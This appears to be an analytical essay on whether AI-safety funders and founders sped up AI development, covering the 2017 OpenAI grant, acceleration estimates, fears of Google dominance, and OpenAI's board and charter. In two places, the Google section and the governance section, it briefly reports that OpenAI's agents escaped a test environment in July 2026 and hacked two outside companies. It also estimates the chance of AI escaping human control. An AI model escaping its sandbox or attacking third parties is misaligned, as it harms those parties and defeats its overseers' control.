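Google's co-founder Sergey Brin (2025) said in *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk at Stanford, that Google "for sure messed up" by investing too little in AI. He said it hadn't taken the transformer seriously enough and was "too scared" to release chatbots because they say "dumb things", while OpenAI "ran with it" (Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin*). This admission reflects worse on Google than Pichai's, so it deserves more weight. But Brin was speaking eight years after the transformer paper, and he may be too hard on decisions that looked sensible at the time.

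Google also had a business reason to wait. It makes most of its money from ads beside search results, and a chatbot that gives wrong answers damages a search engine. At the start of February 2023, Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft, which sells workplace software, had more to gain. The same article judged ChatGPT's answers too inaccurate and out of date for Bing, days before Microsoft announced its Bing chatbot.

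Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT too. The company said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. It released Claude later, when the gap between Claude and other public systems was smaller. By this account, Anthropic gave up a lead of about half a year to avoid starting a race, which OpenAI then started by releasing ChatGPT.

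This is good evidence that a lab can hold back a release, but only until another lab releases something similar. It does little to show that chatbots would have arrived just as soon without the worried backers, because Anthropic's founders had learned to build them at OpenAI. Google's chatbot is a better comparison. Without those backers, some company would probably still have released a good chatbot within a year or two of November 2022, but the rush of investment might have been smaller or started later.

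Even if ChatGPT came a year early, that doesn't mean AGI will too. Chip factories and power stations take years to build, and companies that start late can catch up by spending faster. Christiano thinks this catching up would cancel most of the benefit of delay. He expects that if people underestimate AI for longer, progress will be slower at first and then more abrupt.

### The 2017 grant and the people who joined

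Remmelt, the same critic of Anthropic, asked in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023) what would have happened if worried funders had not paid for the early labs. Dustin Moskovitz, who provided the money for Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, gives the fullest answer for that grant.

Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without the grant at "effectively 0%", which is easy to accept, since OpenAI already existed. More importantly, he thinks that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so would have created its for-profit company and raised more money before 2019, though the other donors might have given more instead. He bases this on reading messages from the time and talking to Holden Karnofsky. He hopes the grant slowed AI down and doubts it sped anything up.

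He also disputes the idea that OpenAI sold a board seat because it was desperate for money. As he remembers it, Sam Altman's attitude was that Open Philanthropy was welcome to join in, with "no worries if not".

One person who argued with Moskovitz thought this ignored the role of luck in research. Suppose, he said, that each $1 million buys one draw from an urn, with a 1% chance of drawing a result that impresses investors. The nonprofit's other donors gave about $105 million in total. On those numbers, OpenAI's chance of at least one impressive result was:

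- Without the grant: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 65%.
- With the grant: 1 − 0.99¹³⁵, or about 74%.

An extra nine percentage points would matter. But if each draw had a 10% chance, OpenAI would almost certainly have succeeded without the grant, and nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth. The result also depends on how much other money was available. With a full $1 billion to spend, OpenAI would have been nearly certain to succeed at either rate.

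Moskovitz replied that OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million to replace the grant, not the $1 billion that Microsoft later invested. He had been on the board of Vicarious, another AI lab, where smaller achievements and an investor excited by the story had been enough to raise money. This argument is persuasive because OpenAI's founders were well known. He also argued that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on its $1 billion of pledges, but that point is weaker because most of the money never arrived.

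The grant may have mattered more as an endorsement than as funding. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Remmelt, thought its main possible harm was encouraging people from effective altruism to work at OpenAI. He guessed that staff with effective altruist motives had together brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, while the effect of the money was "relatively tiny". But he didn't think most of them worked there because of the grant. He called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made, because of the influence it bought.

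Nick Laing, who was arguing against the grant in the same discussion, was surprised by the range because he had not expected that having these people at OpenAI instead of others would make so much difference. Greenblatt gave no calculation and said his estimate was higher than those of most people he talked to.

When asked about the grant in a 2023 interview, Karnofsky agreed that faster progress is bad, all else being equal. But he guessed that without OpenAI, some other company would have done similar work with less interest in the risks. If he is right, critics should compare OpenAI with that company.

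### How much sooner?

Christiano is one of the few people from the labs who have publicly estimated how much they sped up AI. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI, but not one of the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

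This estimate is compatible with Greenblatt's because it is for a single person and his is for a group. If 50 people each brought AI forward by about four days, their combined effect would be 200 days, which is within Greenblatt's range. Simple addition probably overstates the total, though, because some of them were doing work that a colleague would otherwise have done.

Christiano and Habryka also tried to estimate the effect of ChatGPT's release. Habryka thought it was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. He put all AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, using a very broad definition, so ChatGPT would have added 2% to 5%. Christiano found that estimate acceptable, and guessed that the extra investment would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or one to four counting the release's other effects. Habryka guessed eight to 16 weeks, because he thought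 the extra money would go more directly into AGI than most AI spending does.

Another participant thought the total was far too high. He calculated that if four large companies each invested $50 billion in a year, each would be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment. He suggested about $50 billion for the major companies combined. The same $10 billion would then be a fifth of the total, making ChatGPT's effect much larger.

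Christiano first objected that people were crediting too many causes for the same boom, since GPT-3, ChatGPT, Google's caution and Microsoft's money cannot each explain all of it. He later acknowledged a limit to this objection. Independent causes partly cancel out, because some push investment up and others push it down. A hundred causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion will typically move the total by about $100 billion, not $1 trillion. So one product could have a $10 billion effect without explaining most of the change.

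Christiano and Habryka disagree more about how technology develops in general than about ChatGPT. Christiano tends to think that basic conditions, such as the cost of computation, drive it, while Habryka puts more weight on chance and particular decisions. Habryka was also more worried about Microsoft and Google joining the race than about the lost weeks, because he thought large companies would be more careless than the labs and harder to regulate.

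| Who | What they were estimating | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz | AI progress, because of the 2017 grant | No sooner, and perhaps later |
| Christiano | Powerful AI, because of his own work at OpenAI | A few days |
| Christiano | AGI, because of ChatGPT's release | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | AGI, because of ChatGPT's release | 8 to 16 weeks |
| Greenblatt | Powerful AI, because of OpenAI staff motivated by AI risk | 6 months to 3 years |
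| Ellen | A product like ChatGPT, because OpenAI existed | At least a few years |

These are all guesses. Ellen's is the largest partly because he is estimating when a chatbot would have arrived, and the arrival date of AGI may have changed much less. Moskovitz, Christiano and Greenblatt each had a reason to think carefully about the question, but Moskovitz and Christiano were also judging their own actions.

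### How much acceleration is too much?

Whether influence over a lab is worth the acceleration depends on four numbers, and a simple example shows how they combine.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20%. A lab has a 30% chance of being decisive, meaning that it builds the system on which the outcome depends. People inside it can cut the risk from its system by 5%, so 20% would become 19%. The overall gain from their influence is:

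0.20 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points.

If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk, because everyone has less time to prepare, then the influence offsets the added risk from 0.3 years of acceleration, or about 3.6 months. If the backers speed AI up by more than that, they make a catastrophe more likely.

Changing one number at a time moves the limit a lot:

| Change to the example | Gain from influence | Acceleration that cancels it |
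|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 points | 3.6 months |
| Catastrophe risk is 50% | 0.75 points | 9 months |
| Lab has a 10% chance of being decisive | 0.1 points | 1.2 months |
| Influence cuts the lab's risk by 20% | 1.2 points | 14.4 months |
| A year of acceleration costs 3 points | 0.3 points | 1.2 months |
| A year of acceleration costs 0.25 points | 0.3 points | 14.4 months |

The second row is a little misleading, because someone who thinks the risk is higher probably also thinks that time to prepare is worth more. If a year of acceleration raises the existing risk by a twentieth, the limit is 3.6 months at any level of risk, because the gain and the harm grow in the same proportion. People who disagree about the odds of catastrophe can therefore agree about whether to join a lab, as long as they agree about how much insiders can do and by what proportion a year of acceleration raises the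 risk.

With the original numbers, Greenblatt's six months of acceleration would be worthwhile only if the staff cut OpenAI's risk by more than about 8%. Three years would require a cut of 50%, which is a lot to expect from employees who don't run the company. If Christiano's estimate of a few days is right, a cut of about 0.2% would justify his own work. The 2017 grant is easier to defend than the staff's work. If Moskovitz is right that the grant caused no acceleration, any good influence made it worthwhile, ignoring what else the money could have bought.

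Greenblatt and Laing debated much the same trade-off with less calculation. Laing suggested that the grant might have sped up the race by 0.001%. Greenblatt replied that this would be an "amazingly good trade" if the grant also made OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment (making AI do what people intend), though he thought the actual speed-up was much larger. Laing liked the argument but guessed that the harm from a 0.1% speed-up would outweigh the benefit of the extra focus. He acknowledged that a decent counterargument could reverse his view.

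If AGI were 15 years away, 0.1% would be about five and a half days. In the example, that loses about 0.015 points, a twentieth of the gain from cutting the lab's risk by 5%. But a lab that is 5% more focused on alignment isn't necessarily 5% safer. Laing's guess makes sense if the extra focus removes less than 0.25% of the risk, which is possible if alignment is very hard.

The harm from losing a year may also depend on which year is lost. Christiano thinks that bringing forward a ChatGPT-style awakening to AI by a week did little harm, because few people were working on AI risk in 2018 and the most useful safety research will come when systems are closer to being dangerous. On that view, speeding up the last year before AGI is much worse than reaching that year sooner. Governments can't make up lost time as easily as researchers can, because elections and legislation take about as long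 whenever AI arrives.

The speedup is also more certain than the benefit. A lab that speeds up the field does so whether or not it turns out to be decisive, but in the example its influence helps only if the lab is decisive. Insiders could do more good than this if other labs copy their methods, or more harm than good if their presence reassures the public about a lab that isn't safe.

### The charge against Anthropic's founders

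In 2025 Ellen accused Anthropic's founders of acting as "moderate accelerationists". He meant that they were concerned about safety and tried to delay some releases, but repeatedly chose actions that sped AI up. One reader objected that "accelerationist" usually means someone who wants to speed things up. Ellen replied that he had added "moderate" to make that distinction, and was describing their actions, not their intentions.

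He thinks they did so much harm by scaling up the GPT models at OpenAI and then starting a competitor that nothing they did later could make up for it. He also rejects the reasons they gave at the time. One was that someone else would have scaled up language models soon anyway, which he disputes by pointing to Google's reluctance.

Another reason was that careful people who got ahead could make the most capable models safe before anyone released them. According to Ellen, Amodei expected OpenAI's leaders to hold back the models his team built. Instead, OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a commercial product. This is Ellen's best example because the plan depended on people Amodei did not control and failed while he was still at OpenAI.

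They also argued that it was safer to use the available computing power early. If companies waited while chips got cheaper, AI might later improve in a sudden jump that nobody was ready for. Ellen replies that someone racing recklessly could use the same excuse, and points out that Altman later sought investment from the United Arab Emirates to make far more chips. Using up spare computing power makes a later jump smaller only if nobody is adding more meanwhile.

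Ellen's conclusion also depends on his belief that nobody can make AGI controllable enough to stay safe, which most of his opponents reject. Because of this belief, he gives almost no weight to the founders' safety research. In the example above, insiders then don't reduce the risk at all, so even one day of acceleration is too much. Readers who think safety research can succeed could agree with his account of what happened but not with his conclusion.

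An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 wrote that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that Hao was an unreliable source on the company. He said he would have quit long ago if he agreed with the essay. He didn't have time to list the errors, and much of what he knew was not public, so outsiders can't check his reply.

Another critic of the essay thought Ellen had misjudged what happens when people who fear AI refuse to build it. He argued that their refusal mainly leaves the work to researchers who care less about the danger, and that slowing the work is a smaller effect. That is a good argument if the worried researchers are easy to replace. But the harder they are to replace, the more their refusal slows the work, and Ellen's history suggests that Amodei's group was quite hard to replace.

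Some people also think Anthropic's own products have done little to speed up AI. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, one defender said that doing slightly better than GPT-4 on selected tests, a year after GPT-4 came out, hardly accelerated the race. Another commenter replied that competitors respond to how good a model seems, as Google had responded to ChatGPT.

Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first funding round, said that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would have raised as much from venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms. He accepted that having investors known to care about safety might have helped the company recruit its first staff. He also argued for owning shares in AI companies because they make him richer if AI advances quickly, which is when he thinks his donations to AI safety matter most.

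Tallinn acknowledged that the criticism is fair if he should choose as if he were deciding for every investor in his position. One investor staying out changes little, but Anthropic might have struggled if all of them had. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for other reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans, take part in something he thought increased the danger, or give himself a financial reason to think well of the company.

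## Why did they fear a Google monopoly, and has one appeared?

Google has no monopoly on advanced AI in late 2026. It has several close rivals, and in August investors worried that it was falling behind two of them. But OpenAI's founders feared something worse than market dominance. They feared that Google would build AGI first, and that whoever controlled it would have more power than anyone could check. No one has built AGI yet, so that could still happen, at Google or elsewhere.

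### What Google had

Buying DeepMind in 2014 gave Google a second leading AI research group. It already had Google Brain, which Jeff Dean, one of Google's most admired engineers, had co-founded in 2011, according to Reuters' *Google shakes up AI leadership, DeepMind CEO Hassabis new chief scientist*.

At the 2026 trial, Elon Musk testified that Google then had "all the money, all the computers and all the talent" for AI (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026). Sam Altman said he almost didn't start OpenAI because Google seemed so far ahead, according to *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). Before the trial, a lawyer asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether Google was by far the dominant company in machine learning around 2015, and he agreed that it was, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*.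 The three men agreed about this even though they or their companies were on opposite sides of the lawsuit.

The best figures on Google's lead come from emails that OpenAI's founders sent and received from 2016 to 2018, so they show how large the lead looked soon after OpenAI started, not before.

| Advantage | Google | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, February 2016 | Employed both of the scientists OpenAI most wanted | None named |
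| Papers submitted to a leading conference, January 2018 | 83 | 20 to 30 from each of Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT |
| Graphics chips for AI, July 2017 | About 100,000 at Google Brain | 15,000 to 20,000 at Facebook, 600 at OpenAI |
| Money | About $250 million in running costs at DeepMind in 2016, excluding computing | About $135 million in total donations to OpenAI's nonprofit |

The figures for papers and DeepMind's costs are from Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had left OpenAI for Tesla. He pointed out that DeepMind was cheap for Google's parent, Alphabet, which had made about $20 billion in profit in 2016. He also said that data helps drive AI progress, but didn't compare Google's data with anyone else's.

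OpenAI's staff had to estimate from outside how many chips their rivals had, so the figure of 100,000 could be far off. Even if the true number was half that, Google Brain had more than 80 times as many chips as OpenAI.

Google's lead in ideas was much smaller. In January 2018 Greg Brockman sent Musk a list of ten important AI results from roughly the previous five years. Google and DeepMind had produced four, graduate students three, and Nvidia, Facebook and OpenAI one each. Brockman was defending OpenAI's record, so he had a reason to make the field look open, but he named each system and its origin.

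Computing power also mattered less in 2015 than it did later, so one of the best reasons to fear Google became much stronger only after OpenAI had started. Ilya Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that a large cluster had once let Google run more experiments, but not bigger ones, so a university lab could still compete. Researchers had only recently learned to combine hundreds of chips in one experiment, he said, and a lab now needed 10 to 100 times as much hardware to keep up.

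Even a large lead doesn't have to become a monopoly. Karpathy thought competitors could copy a published method almost immediately. To keep everyone else out, Google would have needed to stop publishing, have far more computing power than anyone else could buy, or build an AI that improved itself too quickly for others to catch up.

### Carelessness, bad values and too much power

Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "speciesist", someone who favours humans over other kinds of mind. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, reports that Musk dated the exchange to a 2015 meeting at which Page predicted that AI would bring utopia. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports Musk's testimony that he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans,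 and that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived.

Musk accused Page of expecting utopia without studying the dangers, which is careless, and of being willing to accept machines replacing people, which reflects different values. Better evidence might change a careless person's mind, but Musk would consider someone with those values dangerous however careful an engineer he was.

Two guests confirmed to the New York Times that the men quarrelled, but this version of the conversation comes from Musk. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it an "oft-told story", and people tend to embellish stories they tell often.

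The insult may also have come too late to be the reason for OpenAI. Altman proposed the lab in May 2015, and on 24 June he sent Musk an outline of its mission and governance, and Musk replied "Agree on all". If the quarrel took place in July, as the New York Times reported, Musk had already accepted the plan. Musk repeated in court that he had wanted an open-source nonprofit, but in November 2015 he wrote to Altman that a standard company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

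In a deposition in September 2025, Musk gave a different reason for the end of his friendship with Page. He said Page stopped speaking to him because he had recruited Sutskever from Google, after Page, Sergey Brin and Demis Hassabis had done all they could to keep Sutskever. This is compatible with the story about the insult, but implies that Musk and Page were still on speaking terms after the insult.

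In their own documents, the founders wrote more about a third fear, that any single owner of AGI would have too much power. In his June 2015 outline, Altman wrote that AGI should be for "individual empowerment" and that the safest future seemed to be one in which many people had it. In April 2016, Musk wrote that they had created OpenAI because AI's power should be widely distributed and "not controlled by any one company or person". Altman told the court in 2026 that no one person should control AGI "no matter how good their intents are", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk made ‘hair-raising’ demands for control of OpenAI, Sam Altman testifies* (2026).

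A new lab helps with each fear in a different way:

- **Google is careless.** The new lab has to be more careful and build AGI first, or persuade Google to copy its precautions.
- **Google's leaders have bad values.** The new lab has to build AGI first, or soon enough afterwards to limit what Google can do.
- **Any single owner would have too much power.** Several labs have to stay close together, or the winner has to share control.

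These aims conflict. People who fear carelessness want the careful lab to win by a wide margin, but that margin should worry people who fear concentrated power, even if the lab is their own. In his outline, Altman tried to deal with this by having five people decide how to use the technology whenever it wasn't obvious. He suggested Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Dustin Moskovitz and himself. Five people are harder to corrupt than one, but Altman proposed to choose all five, and they would have been deciding for everyone else.

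### "One mind to rule the world"

Musk made his best-known remark about DeepMind in an email about pay. In February 2016 Brockman asked him how much OpenAI should offer new researchers. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise they would "get whipped by Deepmind". He wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

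He didn't explain the phrase or quote Hassabis. He may have meant that Hassabis wanted to rule, or that DeepMind wanted to build one supreme AI. Brockman described the opposite approach a month later, in answers he drafted for Wired. He wrote that if many AI agents had about the same abilities, they could keep any bad one in check.

Musk's circle kept worrying about Hassabis. On 16 February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to OpenAI who was close to Musk, wrote to him that a good future was very unlikely "if someone doesn't slow Demis down". Musk doubted that he could meaningfully slow Hassabis down. He left OpenAI's board four days later. In December he told OpenAI's leaders that humanity's future was unfortunately in Hassabis's hands.

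DeepMind's history gives some reasons to doubt this picture of Hassabis. In 2012 he had added AI to Musk's list of possible disasters. He and his co-founders sold to Google on condition that an independent board would oversee any AGI. That would be an odd demand from someone who wanted to be a dictator, though it could also have left more power with DeepMind's founders and less with Google. DeepMind also shared much of its research. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's algorithms and credited OpenAI in its papers.

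DeepMind's founders also believed they understood the risks unusually well. If they were right, a long lead for DeepMind was good for everyone, because it gave careful people more time. A rival that closed the gap would take that time away, even if its founders meant well.

### The "AGI dictatorship" email

By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were planning a for-profit company because they needed far more money than donors were giving. Musk wrote on 13 September that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of it, but that this would change quickly. He imagined a board of 12 to 16 people. On a board of 16 he would appoint four members, giving him 25% of the votes, the minimum he said he would be comfortable with.

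A week later Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. OpenAI (2024) published the email in full apart from some names. Sutskever and Brockman shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an AGI dictatorship, but objected that the planned company would also let Musk become a dictator if he wanted to.

They didn't accuse Musk of planning this, and he had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. But during the negotiations he had insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They thought he would keep control once the company got close to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They also rejected his argument that their power to resign would restrain him, because by then the company would matter more than any individual.

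In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement and didn't understand why he wanted so much to be chief executive. They also admitted that the prospect of making money within two or three years had kept them from objecting to Musk's terms earlier.

Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying with the nonprofit.

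Altman's testimony in 2026 made Musk's demands sound more extreme. He said Musk had at one point asked for 90% of the shares and wouldn't promise in writing to give up long-term control. He also recalled that when the others asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said it might pass to his children. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility, and his account helped OpenAI's case. But the 2017 email is harder to dismiss, since Sutskever and Brockman wrote it years before the lawsuit, when they still hoped to work with Musk.

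The founders also applied this argument to Musk, their main donor, and lost his funding, which weakens the idea that they simply disliked Google. But if good intentions don't make it safe for one person to control AGI, the argument also applies to anyone who runs OpenAI, including Altman.

### More labs and less time

Objections to this reasoning reached the founders within weeks of OpenAI's launch. On 2 January 2016, someone whose name is omitted from the published email wrote to Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make the world more dangerous. The sender pointed him to *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

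Musk forwarded the message, and Sutskever summarised the essay's argument in his reply. AI might go very suddenly from modest to overwhelming abilities, and a safe version might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, if OpenAI had published everything, someone unscrupulous with enough hardware could build the unsafe one first. Sutskever therefore said OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

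In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between the control problem, how to make an AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem, how to ensure that whoever has such an AI uses it for the common good. Sharing AI widely may help with the political problem, since a small group would find it harder to keep the technology to itself. But sharing code and scientific results could also narrow the gap between competitors just before advanced AI arrives. A lab might then lose the race by adopting any safety measure that takes time or makes its system less capable. Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and goals was more clearly good, and that most kinds of openness would help in the short term.

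His argument about lost time applies to founding a new lab as well as to publishing research. A developer two years ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to two years on safety and still finish first, but one with a three-month lead can spend only three months.

How much this matters depends on whether the leader would use the extra time for safety work. Suppose there is a 20% risk of disaster, two years of safety work would halve it, and there is a 30% chance that Google would do the work. Google's lead then cuts the risk by an average of 3 percentage points (30% of 10). A new lab that removes the lead lowers the overall risk only if it reduces other dangers, such as abuse of power, by more than that. If Page was as careless as Musk believed, Google would have wasted its lead, so removing it would have added almost no risk. The added risk would have been large if DeepMind's founders would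 have controlled the work and were as careful as they believed they were.

Brockman's hope that many AIs would check each other fits the political problem better than the control problem. If each lab has an independent 5% chance of building an AI that escapes human control, the chance that at least one of five labs does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Labs copy each other's methods, so the chances aren't independent and the true figure would be lower. It would still be at least 5%, unless competition made the labs safer.

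OpenAI's leaders knew about the danger of a race. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018. He said OpenAI wasn't willing to destroy the world in a close race to build AGI. But he also proposed expanding from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020, with custom chips and a huge data centre. He didn't say in the email at what point OpenAI would drop out.

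OpenAI's founders meant it as a counterweight to Google. But Karpathy told Musk the same day that if OpenAI couldn't compete with Google and kept publishing its research, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a much larger scale.

### Who is competing in late 2026

Google's main problem in the summer of 2026 was keeping up with its competitors. It had planned to release the flagship version of its latest Gemini model in June but still hadn't by early August. Reuters reported that investors and others in the industry worried Google was falling behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

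On 5 August Hassabis gave up running DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He said that AGI was close and that he wanted to concentrate on long-term strategy. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) links the reorganisation to the delays and a series of departures. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over daily operations, reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Zilis had thought in 2018 that someone had to slow Hassabis down, but by 2026 Hassabis was handing over management of the lab and would have few people reporting to him.

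Google has also lost some of the researchers who made it look unbeatable. Dean and several other senior engineers left to start a company called Discovery Loop. Noam Shazeer, who had helped lead Gemini, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, joined Anthropic, according to AFP's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

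Google is still in the race. Many people in the industry thought it had closed the gap with Gemini 3 in November 2025. On 30 September 2026 it announced another frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, according to 9to5Google. The leading companies have been overtaking each other within months.

AFP names Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among Google's competitors, along with DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The two Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run. These models generally trail the best closed ones by months. This makes a monopoly on today's AI very hard to keep, since nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have copied. The short gap also gives a leading lab only months for extra safety work before others catch up, which is the situation Bostrom warned about.

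Google has financial ties to some of its competitors. It plans to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down*. It invested $10 billion in April, and the other $30 billion depends on Anthropic meeting performance targets. Google is also investing in Dean's new company and will be its cloud provider. These investments don't necessarily give Google any say over what the companies do, but Google will make money if they succeed.

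Today's competition is also limited evidence about who will control AGI. If AI begins to do most AI research, a lab three months ahead may improve faster than its rivals and widen its lead. Even with six close competitors in 2026, one lab could dominate by the time AGI arrives.

### Would others have competed anyway?

In January 2018 Musk warned that without "immediate and dramatic action" everyone except Google would become irrelevant. The predicted outcome now looks badly wrong, but OpenAI's success doesn't refute his warning, because OpenAI did take dramatic action by turning to investors for billions of dollars. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are better evidence against his warning, because they became serious competitors without money from OpenAI's donors.

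Other companies were already interested in AI when the founders were planning. Facebook was bidding for the same researchers as OpenAI and had perhaps a fifth as many chips as Google Brain. Nadella testified that Microsoft was following DeepMind's work and looking for a way to take part. In July 2017 Musk sent his colleagues an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Google had also published the transformer, so its competitors could build on it. With this much money and knowledge outside Google, a lasting monopoly would have been unlikely even if OpenAI had never existed.

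But the two companies that worried Google's investors in 2026 were OpenAI and Anthropic, which the early backers helped to create. Microsoft entered the chatbot race with OpenAI's technology. Without these labs, Google would probably have faced weaker competition for some years, though it might also have moved more slowly, since it sped up in response to ChatGPT. The founders can therefore take much more credit for how close the competition is than for Google having competitors at all.

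Whether they should want that credit depends on what they feared. Close competition is at least a partial success for someone who feared a single owner. But for someone who feared carelessness, the new labs also had to be safer than Google, and it was OpenAI's agents that escaped a test environment in July 2026 and hacked two outside companies. Musk's fear about Page's values is even harder to assess, because nobody knows what Page would have done with AGI or whether the decision would have been his.

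## Did a board seat and founding rules let insiders steer OpenAI?

OpenAI could be a safer builder of AGI than Google only if somebody could hold it to its mission. For that, its founders and donors relied on board members who worried about AI and on rules that put humanity's interests above profit.

Board seats and founding rules gave insiders some influence over OpenAI, but not enough to win a serious conflict. In November 2023 the board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. Five days later there was an agreement for him to return, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

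### How the rules were meant to work

OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so nobody could take it over by buying shares. Its board chose the chief executive and elected new directors.

In an email of 20 November 2015, which OpenAI later published, Altman proposed a board of himself, Elon Musk, Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders. The bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity, and researchers' contracts would mention the rule. Musk objected to other parts of the structure but not to this rule.

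Altman's rule had two gaps. It covered releasing a technology but not building it, although a system can do harm before it is released, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It also depended on managers recognising a danger and bringing it to the board. Helen Toner, who became a director in 2021, said in 2024 that the board had learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Managers who thought ChatGPT was a harmless demonstration would have had no reason to ask for the board's consent.

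In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter stating that its main duty was to humanity. The Charter promised that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. "Close" would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects were careful and how close they were, so the promise depended on the judgement of whoever ran the lab.

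### What Open Philanthropy wanted for its $30 million

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed to support OpenAI's overall budget and put Karnofsky on the board, where he and one other director would oversee the lab's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy thought the money alone would probably do some good, but it was mainly paying for the partnership.

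Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a lab outside universities and government that employed top researchers, was advancing the field and was trying to build transformative AI. It expected such labs to be essential for giving safety researchers a good place to work, making concern about AI more respectable, and shaping policy if transformative AI seemed near. Through a partnership, it would also learn about the field and meet leading researchers, who might then take up safety problems.

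Another reason was flexibility. Open Philanthropy found it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a position that let it respond to many possible futures, rather than a grant for one line of research. It also usually avoided supplying too much of any organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other large donors.

When OpenAI launched, it stressed spreading AI widely, while Open Philanthropy thought that labs might need to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had moved towards that view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear disagreement left. It considered OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned" with it, and thought their different starting assumptions would make for useful discussions. This judgement of the leaders mattered a lot, because a single director can't outvote colleagues and has to persuade them.

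Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI roughly once a week and argue for alignment research, careful study of the policy problems AI might create, and high-quality basic research. Basic research could just as easily make AI more capable as make it safer.

Open Philanthropy also wrote down how it would judge the partnership. It planned an informal review each year, with three main questions:

- Has the partnership changed what OpenAI does, or what Open Philanthropy thinks?
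- Is OpenAI still one of the few leading labs?
- How far do OpenAI's leaders agree with Open Philanthropy about the main risks from AI?

At the end of the three years, Open Philanthropy would review the grant more closely. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing AI risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one.

### The founders go looking for billions

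OpenAI began to change soon after Open Philanthropy's grant. In July 2017, four months after the grant, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI's spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, though he thought AGI might need less than $10 billion of hardware. Nine days later, Greg Brockman outlined a plan for OpenAI to remain a nonprofit until the end of the year, become a for-profit research and hardware company in 2018, and turn into a government project at some unknown date.

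The founders then discussed possible structures for about six weeks. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others and later joined the board, testified about this period at the 2026 trial, according to Local News Matters (2026). Karnofsky was supposed to help oversee governance. His name doesn't appear in the emails that OpenAI published from these talks, although OpenAI blacked out some names. If he had no part in the talks, his board seat gave him little say in that year's most important governance question.

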